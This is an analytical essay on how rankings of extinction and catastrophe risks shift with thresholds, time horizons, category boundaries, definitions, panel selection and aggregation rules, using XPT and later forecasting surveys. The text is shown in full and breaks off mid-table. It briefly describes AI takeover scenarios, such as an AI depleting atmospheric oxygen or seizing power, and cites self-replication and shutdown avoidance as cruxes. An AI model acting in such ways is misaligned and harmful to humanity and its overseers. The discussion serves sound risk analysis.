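Teams discussing AI also considered remote populations. One pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and another compared isolated villagers to raccoons, which an AI would have no reason to exterminate. But a nuclear war ends when the weapons run out, while a hostile AI could keep attacking or destroy something everybody needs. One team imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. Most superforecasters evidently found such scenarios unlikely, but if one happened, living on a remote island would help less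 than it would in a nuclear war.

Pathogens show the same pattern. Natural pathogens are rated slightly more likely than engineered ones to cause a catastrophe (1% versus 0.8%), but engineered ones are rated more than five times as likely to cause extinction. This makes sense if a designer could combine high lethality with wide spread, which natural diseases rarely do. Even then, an extrapolation that Besiroglu (2019) reports in *Ragnarök Question Series* gives only a 10% chance of extinction after a biological attack that kills more than 5 billion people.

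AI therefore overtakes nuclear weapons at some threshold between 7.2 billion and 5,000 survivors. A switch point is the value of an input at which two threats change places. The tournament can't locate this one because it included no questions about thresholds in between, so a government can't use the table to determine which threat is more likely to kill half of humanity.

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines a nuclear catastrophe as at least 10 million deaths by 2045, about an eightieth of the XPT's threshold. The lower threshold should produce a higher probability, but the superforecasters in that study gave 1%, while those in the XPT gave 1.83% for the far deadlier event by 2050. The two studies asked different people at different times, and the XPT allowed five more years, so the gap doesn't show that any forecaster was inconsistent.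 Still, forecasters may respond more to the general idea of a nuclear catastrophe than to the number of deaths in the definition.

### How far ahead the question looks

When the XPT ended in October 2022, 2030 was about eight years away and 2100 about seventy-eight. If a risk is small and constant from year to year, its probability by 2100 should be about ten times its probability by 2030. The forecasts for natural causes fit this well, with an elevenfold rise for extinction, as do the forecasts for a nuclear catastrophe, which rise eightfold. The forecast for extinction from AI, however, rises 3,800-fold.

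An AI capable of killing everyone did not exist in 2022. Much of the teams' argument about AI was over whether a sufficiently advanced system would arrive in time, and a later date allows more time for that. Nuclear weapons already existed, so the 74-fold rise for nuclear extinction is harder to explain. Superforecasters expected the number of nuclear powers to grow from 9 in 2024 to 11 in 2050, and the world's stockpile to grow from 12,700 warheads in 2024 to 13,500 in 2040, but both increases are far smaller than 74-fold. Some of the rise may come from the difficulty of telling a probability of 0.001% from one of 0.01%.

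The estimated probability that AI causes extinction by 2030 is a tenth of the estimate for nuclear weapons, but by 2050 it is three times the nuclear estimate. If the ratio grew by the same factor every year, AI would overtake nuclear weapons in about 2043 or 2044. Lists for 2040 and 2050 would then have different threats at the top, even though they reflected the same beliefs held by the same people.

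The switch date depends heavily on when people expect advanced AI. In the survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and their median for 2200 was 3%. Someone who held both the 0.225% and the 1% estimates could consistently give AGI by 2070 a probability of at most 22.5%, because a higher probability would push the overall estimate above 0.225%. Someone who accepted the 1% but was 90% sure of AGI by 2070 would put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at no less than 0.9%, about twelve times the median for nuclear weapons.

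The same belief about when AGI will arrive could also change the order of the catastrophe list. AI's 2.13% would pass the 4% for nuclear weapons if it doubled, and the survey's assumption about AGI more than quadrupled the extinction estimate. The organisers didn't ask for a catastrophe estimate under that assumption, but nuclear weapons probably rank first in large part because of doubts about how soon AGI would come.

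These doubts date from a month before the release of ChatGPT. The institute now knows the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (*What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*), but those were short-run questions, which can't settle the order for 2100. A newer estimate with the same threshold comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, where a user called lbiii (2024) asked *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* The 76 forecasters there gave a probability of 2%, five times the XPT superforecasters' median. They are a different group from the superforecasters, so the estimate's later date may explain only part of the gap.

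### Lumping and splitting

Whoever draws up a list of threats decides how finely to divide them. Splitting a category gives each part a lower probability than the whole, so the parts can rank lower even though the total danger is the same.

As a single category, biological threats rank third for extinction by 2100, at about 0.012%, ahead of non-biological natural causes at 0.0043%. If the category is split, engineered pathogens stay third, but natural pathogens fall to last, below asteroids and supervolcanoes. For a catastrophe, the combined biological risk is 1.8%, close behind AI's 2.13%, but the larger of its two parts is less than half of AI's figure. Splitting the category would probably make readers worry less about disease.

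The XPT divided pathogens into two categories but treated AI as one. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp object that leading works on existential risk treat AI as a uniform danger, although the routes to disaster differ and rest on different guesses. If the organisers had divided AI into systems that seize power, people who misuse AI, and failures in critical infrastructure, and each part had received a third of AI's total probability, the ranking would have changed. For a catastrophe, each part would have 0.71%, and AI would fall from second place to a three-way tie below both kinds of pathogen. For extinction, each part would have about 0.127%, and the three would fill the top three places. AI would have to be divided into six equal parts before each fell below nuclear weapons for extinction, so AI's first place for extinction is much less sensitive to the division than its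 second place for a catastrophe.

Moving a boundary between categories can change the order just as much. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, points out that the question about extinction from causes outside human control excluded natural pathogens. If "natural causes" included them, their estimated probability of causing a catastrophe by 2100 would rise from 0.05% to about 1.05%, above that of engineered pathogens. In Ord's table, climate change, other environmental damage and nuclear war each have a risk of 1 in 1,000. Combining the first two into one category would give it a risk of about 2 in 1,000 and rank it above nuclear war.

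Some threats are treated as part of others. The 2008 survey separated nuclear war from nuclear terrorism, but the XPT's organisers asked about "incidents involving nuclear weapons" so that both would count. Nanotechnology weapons, joint first in 2008, have no row in the XPT table, but several teams mentioned tiny self-replicating machines as one way an AI might kill people.

Adding the pathogen medians can also mislead, because the sum of two medians is not necessarily the median of the sums. Suppose three forecasters give engineered pathogens 0.1%, 0.8% and 5%, and give natural pathogens 3%, 1% and 0.2%, respectively. The medians are 0.8% and 1%, as in the XPT, and they add up to 1.8%. But the forecasters' own totals are 3.1%, 1.8% and 5.2%, with a median of 3.1%, which would put biological threats ahead of AI. Only a single question about all pathogens could have shown whether the XPT's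 superforecasters would also have ranked biological threats above AI.

### Disasters that belong in two rows

An AI might help someone design a pathogen, or set off a nuclear war by misreading a warning. The XPT's nuclear question used a "but-for" test, which counted deaths if the disaster would have been extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before it. That included deaths from nuclear winter and deaths in a nuclear war that an AI started. But Hadshar lists nuclear weapons and bioweapons among the ways teams thought an AI could cause a catastrophe, so at least some forecasters must have had the same wars and plagues in mind when they answered the AI question.

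The order can depend on how a panel classifies catastrophes that fit two categories. Suppose the true chances are 2% for a nuclear catastrophe without AI, 1.5% for an AI catastrophe without nuclear weapons, and 1% for a nuclear catastrophe that AI sets off. Nuclear risk ranks first, at 3% to 1.5%, if the panel counts the last group as nuclear, but AI ranks first, at 2.5% to 2%, if the panel counts it as AI.

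| Where the shared 1% counts | Nuclear weapons | AI | Sum of the rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| In both rows | 3% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Under nuclear weapons only | 3% | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Under AI only | 2% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

If these cases can't happen together, the chance of any of them is 4.5%. Counting the shared 1% twice makes the rows add up to more than the total. The general rule subtracts the overlap:

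P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

In the XPT, superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI as a cause of catastrophe by 2100, and only a large overlap between the two categories would reverse that order. If they counted AI-started nuclear wars in both estimates, removing those wars from the nuclear estimate would put AI first only if such wars made up more than 47% of the nuclear risk. If they counted those wars only as nuclear, moving them to the AI estimate would put AI first if such wars made up more than about 23%. Nobody asked the forecasters how large the share was, but both figures seem high for people who thought an AI catastrophe fairly unlikely.

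The tournament's overall figures can't be used to check for double counting. The superforecasters' estimates for individual threats add up to 7.98% for a catastrophe by 2100, less than the 9.05% they gave for any cause, and to 0.47% for extinction, less than half of their 1% overall. The gaps may come from threats that weren't listed separately, or from the fact that medians for individual threats don't necessarily add up to the median for the total, and either could hide a good deal of overlap.

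Counting the same disaster in two rows does no harm if nobody adds the rows. An official in charge of AI policy has good reason to want the AI row to include every disaster that AI could cause, and an official in charge of nuclear weapons has good reason to want the nuclear row to include disasters that involve both. But comparing a row that includes these shared disasters with one that leaves them out causes problems.

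### Climate change as a cause and as a contributor

Ord separates direct risks, which could destroy humanity's potential on their own, from "risk factors", which make other disasters more likely. Climate change ranks low as a direct risk. Ord's estimate for it is 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his estimate for AI, and the XPT table has no row for it. ÓhÉigeartaigh frames his review around what could kill everyone and how likely that is, which also directs attention to threats that could do so alone.

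Cremer and Kemp think this is the wrong question to ask about climate change. Hazards interact with one another and with the weaknesses of the societies they strike, so adding up the direct damage and checking whether it kills everyone misses much of the danger. They would ask how much a process raises the overall likelihood of extinction, given the state the world is in. In symbols, roughly:

contribution of climate change = chance of extinction with it − chance of extinction without it

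Suppose warming makes extinction through nuclear war 20% more likely, by causing droughts and famines that set nuclear powers against each other, and suppose the superforecasters' 0.074% already includes this effect. Without warming, the figure would be 0.074 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.062%. Climate change therefore contributes 0.012% through nuclear war alone, the same as the figure for all pathogens combined. If warming makes extinction through nuclear war only 5% more likely, it contributes about 0.0035%, less than asteroids and the other natural causes. Nobody knows which percentage is closer to the truth, so on this definition climate change could rank anywhere from joint third to last, even before adding its effects on other threats.

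Under the XPT's own but-for test, climate change could also count as a cause of deaths in a nuclear war. If warming caused a drought, and two countries fought a nuclear war over water that they would not have fought otherwise, both the warming and the weapons would pass the test. Cremer and Kemp describe a more complicated case, in which governments cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. If a nuclear war then disabled the spraying system for a long time, temperatures would rise sharply, which could be catastrophic. Past emissions, the spraying and the war would all have been necessary for the deaths, but a list that allows one cause per disaster would include only one of them.

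If a ranking includes contributing causes, there is no obvious limit to which ones it should count. Rivalry between great powers and incompetent government make almost every disaster on the list more likely. If they were included, they might rank first, and their contributions would overlap so much that the ranking would be hard to interpret. A list of direct causes leaves out much of the danger, but forecasters can at least tell what they have to estimate.

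Cremer and Kemp answer that deciding which causes count as direct is itself speculative. AI counts as a direct risk although nobody has built the system in question and the account of how it would kill everyone is incomplete. They point out that Ord himself calls AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". In their view, researchers rank such threats first because speculative ways of killing everyone are hard to rule out, and rank climate change lower although they have far more data about it.

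A danger can be both speculative and large, so calling AI risk speculative is not enough to argue against ranking it first. A stronger argument is that forecasters should apply the same standard to every risk. A forecaster who counts the wars AI might start and the viruses it might help design, but counts only deaths from heat and hunger for climate change, makes AI look more dangerous relative to climate change than a single standard would.

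### The values inside a definition

Cremer and Kemp also object to the moral assumptions in definitions of existential risk. They trace the usual definitions to what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which holds that humans should be free to develop into something beyond human, that a larger total of wellbeing is always better, and that the far future matters most. In Bostrom's fuller account, permanently failing to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. On that definition, a complete ranking must include technological stagnation, and a permanent ban on advanced AI might reduce the risk from AI while increasing the risk of stagnation.

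Ord's definition does not specify what humanity's "potential" is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on the question. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can list the threats to something before deciding what it is. They also ask how much potential must be lost, and how permanently, before a disaster counts as existential.

These gaps can change a ranking even among people who agree on every fact. Suppose two forecasters give nuclear war a 0.1% chance of killing everyone and a further 1% chance of leaving survivors who farm and hunt but never rebuild industry. Both give engineered pandemics 0.5%, all of it extinction. The first forecaster thinks humanity would lose its potential without industry, so she puts nuclear war at 1.1%, above pandemics. The second thinks people could live well without it, so he counts only the extinction risk, 0.1%, and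 ranks nuclear war below pandemics. If the published list shows only their totals, they will appear to disagree about how dangerous nuclear war is rather than about what counts as an existential catastrophe.

*Existential risk assessment*, a reply to Baum's comments on the 2020 paper by Beard, Rowe and Fox, raises the concern that "existential catastrophe" can both describe an event and judge how bad it is. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Sundaram and Mani's 2025 review for the United Nations disaster agency and the International Science Council, found several definitions in use but none that everyone accepts.

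The best reply to the objection is that critics can dispute a definition only if it is clearly stated. Cremer and Kemp concede much of this. They write that Bostrom's open commitment to particular values makes his view easier to reject than a neutral-sounding definition that assumes the same values without saying so. A critic who doesn't mind technological stagnation can drop that row and keep the others, but if "humanity's potential" is left undefined, she can't tell which part of an estimate to drop. Cremer and Kemp therefore suggest studying the likelihood of catastrophe and extinction separately from the question of which futures are worth having.

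The XPT's definitions are largely explicit. A reader may disagree with the threshold of 5,000 survivors for extinction, but she knows what it is. Defining extinction by the number of survivors is still a choice about what matters. If an AI took permanent control of the world and left everyone alive, or a nuclear war ended civilisation for good but spared a million people, the XPT would not count it as extinction, while Ord would count it as an existential catastrophe. His definition would raise the estimates for both AI and nuclear weapons. AI's lead would grow or shrink depending on which estimate rose more, which the superforecasters did not have to judge.

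## Why experts and superforecasters give different rankings

Most of the XPT figures cited so far for individual threats came from the superforecasters, and the tournament's experts were much more worried. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe, the medians were 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. In percentage points, the two groups differed most on AI and least on nuclear war. Few participants changed their minds during four months of debate.

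The pattern is different when the estimates are compared as ratios. The table gives each group's median estimate of the probability of extinction by 2100. The expert figures for AI, nuclear weapons and pathogens come from specialists in those fields.

| Threat | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
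| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | roughly 1.4% | 140 |
| Natural causes other than pathogens | 0.0043% | about 0.004% | 1 |
| Any cause | 1% | 6% | 6 |

The expert figure for pathogens is a rough reconstruction. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) used the tournament's forecasts to estimate that experts put the yearly extinction risk from advanced biotechnology 140 times higher than superforecasters did. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.01% by 140 gives 1.4%.

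AI comes first in both columns, at about five times the figure for nuclear weapons. The groups differ over second place, with superforecasters ranking nuclear weapons above engineered pathogens and the experts ranking them below, as Ord does. The experts' order would hold even if Clancy's factor were much too high, because any factor above 55 puts their figure for pathogens above their 0.55% for nuclear weapons.

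The AI experts estimated a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, while the superforecasters estimated a 4% chance for nuclear weapons. Comparing those two figures would put AI first by three to one, but the superforecasters ranked AI second.

Clancy asked whether philanthropists should pay to speed up science, given that faster science may bring engineered pandemics sooner. He found that the answer can depend heavily on whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. In one version of his model, if the experts are right, anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not speed up science. That threshold is vastly higher if the superforecasters are right, and Clancy leans towards their view.

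The groups agreed more on how to allocate resources. Hadshar reports that both gave AI the largest share when the organisers asked them to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats. The organisers also asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on these threats. Both groups again gave AI the most, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear weapons.

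### Disagreement inside each group

The gap between the medians is small compared with the disagreement within each group. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. The 29 AI experts disagreed less. Apart from two outliers, their answers were spread fairly evenly from about 1 in 1,000 to near certainty. Even without the zeros and the highest and lowest 5% of answers, the two groups' combined estimates ranged from about 1 in a million to 37%.

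Much of this range consists of numbers so small that the people who gave them may not have meant anything precise. Someone who answers 1 in 10 million and someone who answers 1 in 10 billion could both mean "it won't happen". But the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 37% reflects a real disagreement about how likely the event is.

People who gave a high probability for one threat also tended to give high ones for the others. Some forecasters may be pessimistic about everything, or may just use bigger numbers. Either tendency would affect the size of their estimates more than the order. If Ana gives AI 3% and nuclear war 0.6%, and Ben gives each a tenth of that, they disagree about the amount of danger but rank the two threats the same way. General pessimism would fit the table's rows for AI and nuclear weapons, where the experts' estimates are higher than the superforecasters' by nearly the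 same factor. It doesn't explain why the factor for engineered pathogens is so much larger, or why the groups agree about asteroids and volcanoes.

### Who becomes an expert on extinction

People who think extinction is very unlikely rarely make a career of preventing it, so specialists may have been worried before they studied the subject. The XPT's experts had closer ties to the field than its superforecasters did. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement treats existential risk as one of its main causes, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes related to existential risk, compared with 11%.

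Self-selection can greatly change a median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard, the audience's median probability that AI would cause extinction or severe disempowerment was between 40% and 60%. The question was adapted from a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The slightly different wording and advances in AI since the survey may explain part of the gap, but people who choose to attend such an event are also unlikely to be typical.

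The 2023 survey also gives reason to doubt that selection explains the whole gap in the XPT. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in general rather than volunteers for a tournament about human extinction, and their 5% is not far from the XPT experts' 3%. (It should be somewhat higher, since it covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction and has no end date.) Worried researchers may have been more likely to answer that survey too, but the tournament's AI experts don't seem to hold unusual views for their field.

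The nuclear estimates also count against this explanation. If the experts had simply absorbed the views of effective altruists, they should have put the risk of extinction from nuclear war close to Ord's 0.1%, or lower, since his figure also covers existential catastrophes other than extinction. They gave 0.55%, as a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out.

It isn't obvious how to recruit a better panel. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts. Panelists chosen for knowing those concepts would understand the arguments better, but more of them would have studied the arguments because they were already worried.

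### Base rates and chains of reasoning

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the eight-week project, which had 11 "concerned" participants and 11 "skeptics". The concerned participants were all experts recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The institute chose people who disagreed strongly, so the two groups started further apart than in the XPT. The concerned group's initial median was a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined to include extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The skeptics' was 0.10%.

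By the end, the median estimate was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Little of even this small change came from the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The two groups understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

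The sceptics and the concerned started from different precedents. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, so the rapid extinction of humanity is unlikely. The concerned reasoned that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans appeared. Both groups relied on a base rate, but no data can settle which class of past events AI belongs to. The concerned were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system.

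The report names four main points of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass humans, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it will remain to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Suppose a catastrophe requires all four to go badly. Someone who gives each a 70% chance of going badly, assuming the earlier ones have, gets 0.7⁴, or 24%, while someone who gives each 18% gets 0.18⁴, or 0.1%. These estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, though neither requires an extreme view on any one step. They almost exactly match the medians the two groups started with.

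The participants also looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find a system with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

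The institute gives an example of a fairly informative crux for a sceptic who starts at 1%. She thinks the worrying event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, her estimate rises to 3.37%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 0.41%. Her average future estimate has to equal her present one:

0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

So even a result that more than triples her estimate leaves her far below 25%.

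Giving more weight to risks that have precedents could plausibly change a ranking, because wars and epidemics have happened many times and an AI takeover never has. This may partly explain why superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons above AI as a cause of catastrophe. But they ranked AI first as a cause of extinction, so they can't have relied on precedent alone.

### How soon AI becomes dangerous

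The adversarial collaboration gives little support to the idea that the rankings differ because experts expect AI to advance faster. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90%, and the concerned 88%, that AI would surpass humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would then replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned expected this by 2045 and the sceptics by 2450.

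The concerned group and the sceptics nearly agreed about the risk from AI over a thousand years. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable in that time, and the sceptics gave a 30% chance.

The relative gap between the two groups' XPT estimates also narrows over longer periods. The AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters' (0.02% and 0.0001%). For extinction by 2050 it is 37 times as high, and by 2100 eight times. The relative gap is also smaller in the follow-up survey, which assumed AGI by 2070.

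| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100, no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| Extinction by 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| Extinction by 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters narrows when they assume AGI, and narrows further when the time horizon is extended by a hundred years. Only 23 experts answered, and their estimates depended on how the scenario was described. When the organisers asked them to assume that world output jumped by more than 15% in a single year, instead of assuming AGI, their median for 2100 was only 3%. Still, both studies suggest that the groups disagree more about how quickly AI could destroy humanity than about whether it could. This disagreement about speed therefore affects a ranking for 2100 much more than it would affect one for 2200.

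### Trouble with small numbers

The experts' estimate of AI risk is eight times the superforecasters', perhaps only because the experts have less practice with probabilities below 1%. They did give estimates that low for asteroids and volcanoes, but those risks have a geological record. For AI, people may look for a number that others have used. The organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, not far from the AI experts' median of 3%.

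The superforecasters had the same list, so it can explain the gap between the groups only if the experts relied on it more. The experts may have done so, because superforecasters practise adjusting away from other people's numbers. For now, difficulty estimating small probabilities explains the very wide spread among the superforecasters better than it explains the gap between the groups.

### Whether a track record can settle it

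Superforecasters earned their name mostly on questions that resolve within about two years, and neither group has a record of forecasting anything 78 years ahead. The organisers hoped the XPT's short-run questions would help make up for this, and 38 of them had resolved by mid-2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst participant groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

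On AI, the experts did better, though neither group did well. The table has the probability that each group gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
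| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

By Bayes's rule, each result should shift the odds towards the experts' view of AI progress by a factor of between two and four. The combined factor would be about 65 if the four results were independent, but rapid improvement in language models would produce all of them at once, so the true factor is probably much closer to the single-question figures. The results are also evidence about how fast AI improves, and a forecaster who was right about mathematics tests could still be wrong about extinction.

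Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters in all six cases, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology.

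The institute also compared forecasters' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risks up to 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so giving extra weight to the more accurate forecasters would have no predictable effect on the ranking.

One likely reason is that the short-run questions didn't separate the two sides well. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. If two people both give an event a 30% chance, its outcome can't favour either of them. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when no result is likely to embarrass them soon. Some of the questions for 2030 should be more informative. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that Nick Bostrom would affirm by then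 that AGI exists.

Reciprocal scores are another possible way to compare forecasters, but they are hard to interpret. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure, only five people, gave extinction from AI by 2100 a median probability of 0.24%, lower than the 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. The superforecasters scored higher than the experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

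Some forecasters with excellent records are also more worried about AI than the typical superforecaster. A reader of the institute's announcement mentioned the forecasting group Samotsvety and the site Metaculus. Both had done well in a 2023 forecasting contest run by the writer Scott Alexander, and both gave higher estimates of AI risk. Two examples are weak evidence, but they make it harder to argue that good forecasters are sceptical of AI risk.

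### What newer surveys measure

The XPT's forecasts are now four years old. Many newer surveys about AI don't include a question about the probability of a disaster, so their results can't replace the XPT's numbers in the ranking.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% saw more benefits than risks in AI and only 9% saw more risks, but the fieldwork took place in summer 2024, before reasoning models appeared. The team also asked respondents what worried them most, and extinction was not the main answer, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. This doesn't show that they think extinction is very unlikely. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were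 more likely than bad ones, and almost half of them still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. This policy preference doesn't show how likely they think extinction is, because a researcher could hold it if she gives extinction a 20% chance, or if she gives it a 1% chance and thinks that is too high.

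Other surveys mostly measure timelines. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years, and a sizable minority feared losing control of AI. The largest regular source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*. It surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

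Superforecasters now expect AGI about as soon as experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably in 2028, while the experts expected this in 2030.

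Comparing surveys from different years can mislead because the results may differ only because different people answered. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) avoids this problem by following individual forecasters. During 2025, three researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their AGI forecasts to later dates, and in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier again. Among 264 experts and superforecasters who answered LEAP surveys in both 2025 and 2026, expectations of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose about twice as much for the superforecasters as for the experts. If the XPT gap came mainly from different views about the pace of AI, superforecasters who now share the experts' timelines should give risk estimates similar to the experts'.

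The next round of LEAP, in May and June 2026, did measure risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) uses the XPT's definition of a catastrophe. The median expert gave AI a 2% chance of causing one by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

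Both groups also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion of damage by 2050. Here the superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts, 70% compared with 62%. But a forecaster can expect an accident that kills 50 people without expecting one that kills 800 million.

### What this does to the 2022 order

The LEAP experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe from any cause, which gives some idea of where AI would rank. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about 67% of the total risk this century to AI. No other threat could then rank higher, unless people counted the same disaster under two threats. If progress is slow, AI's share is about 30%, and nuclear war could well rank above it.

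Suppose the superforecasters' 4% for nuclear weapons is still right, and that AI progress will be either slow or rapid, with probability q of being rapid. AI then overtakes nuclear weapons when

10% × q + 2% × (1 − q) > 4%

which means q above 25%. The LEAP experts' own timelines put them a little below this switch point. They gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, or about 20% overall. Rapid progress by 2030 is a more demanding condition, so it should be less likely than that. But progress could also be somewhere between slow and rapid, which would raise AI's figure.

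The calculation combines two panels, two years and several medians, so it can't establish the order of the risks. But it does show that a modest change in views about AI progress is enough to reverse that order, and recent forecasts of AI progress have tended to be too low. In spring 2026, the LEAP groups' median forecasts for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year were between 3 and 3.5 hours. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Nuclear weapons ranked only narrowly first for catastrophe in 2022, and that ranking now depends on a view of AI that even the superforecasters have been abandoning. Both groups already ranked AI first for extinction, and faster progress would increase its lead.

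Nuclear risk may also have changed since 2022. If a list uses an AI estimate that is updated every few months but a four-year-old estimate for nuclear war, AI could move up the list only because nobody had estimated nuclear risk again.

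## How many answers are combined into one number

When a panel disagrees as widely as the XPT's forecasters did about AI, the order of the list can depend on the aggregation rule, the formula that turns everyone's probabilities into one number. Suppose five people give these probabilities of extinction from two threats:

| Person | Threat A | Threat B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.5% |
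| 3 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 50% | 2% |

They roughly agree about B, but the highest answer for A is 50,000 times the lowest. In the rules below, p₁ to pₙ are the answers of n people.

- The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ n.
- The median is the middle answer, or the mean of the two middle ones if n is even.
- A trimmed mean leaves out the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the other n − 2k.
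- The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each answer into odds, o = p ÷ (1 − p). The combined odds are O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and the combined probability is O ÷ (1 + O).
- Extremizing adds a step to another rule. It raises the combined odds to a power d greater than 1, which moves the result away from 50% and towards 0% or 100%.

| Rule | Threat A | Threat B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
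| Arithmetic mean | 10.2% | 1% | A |
| Median | 0.1% | 1% | B |
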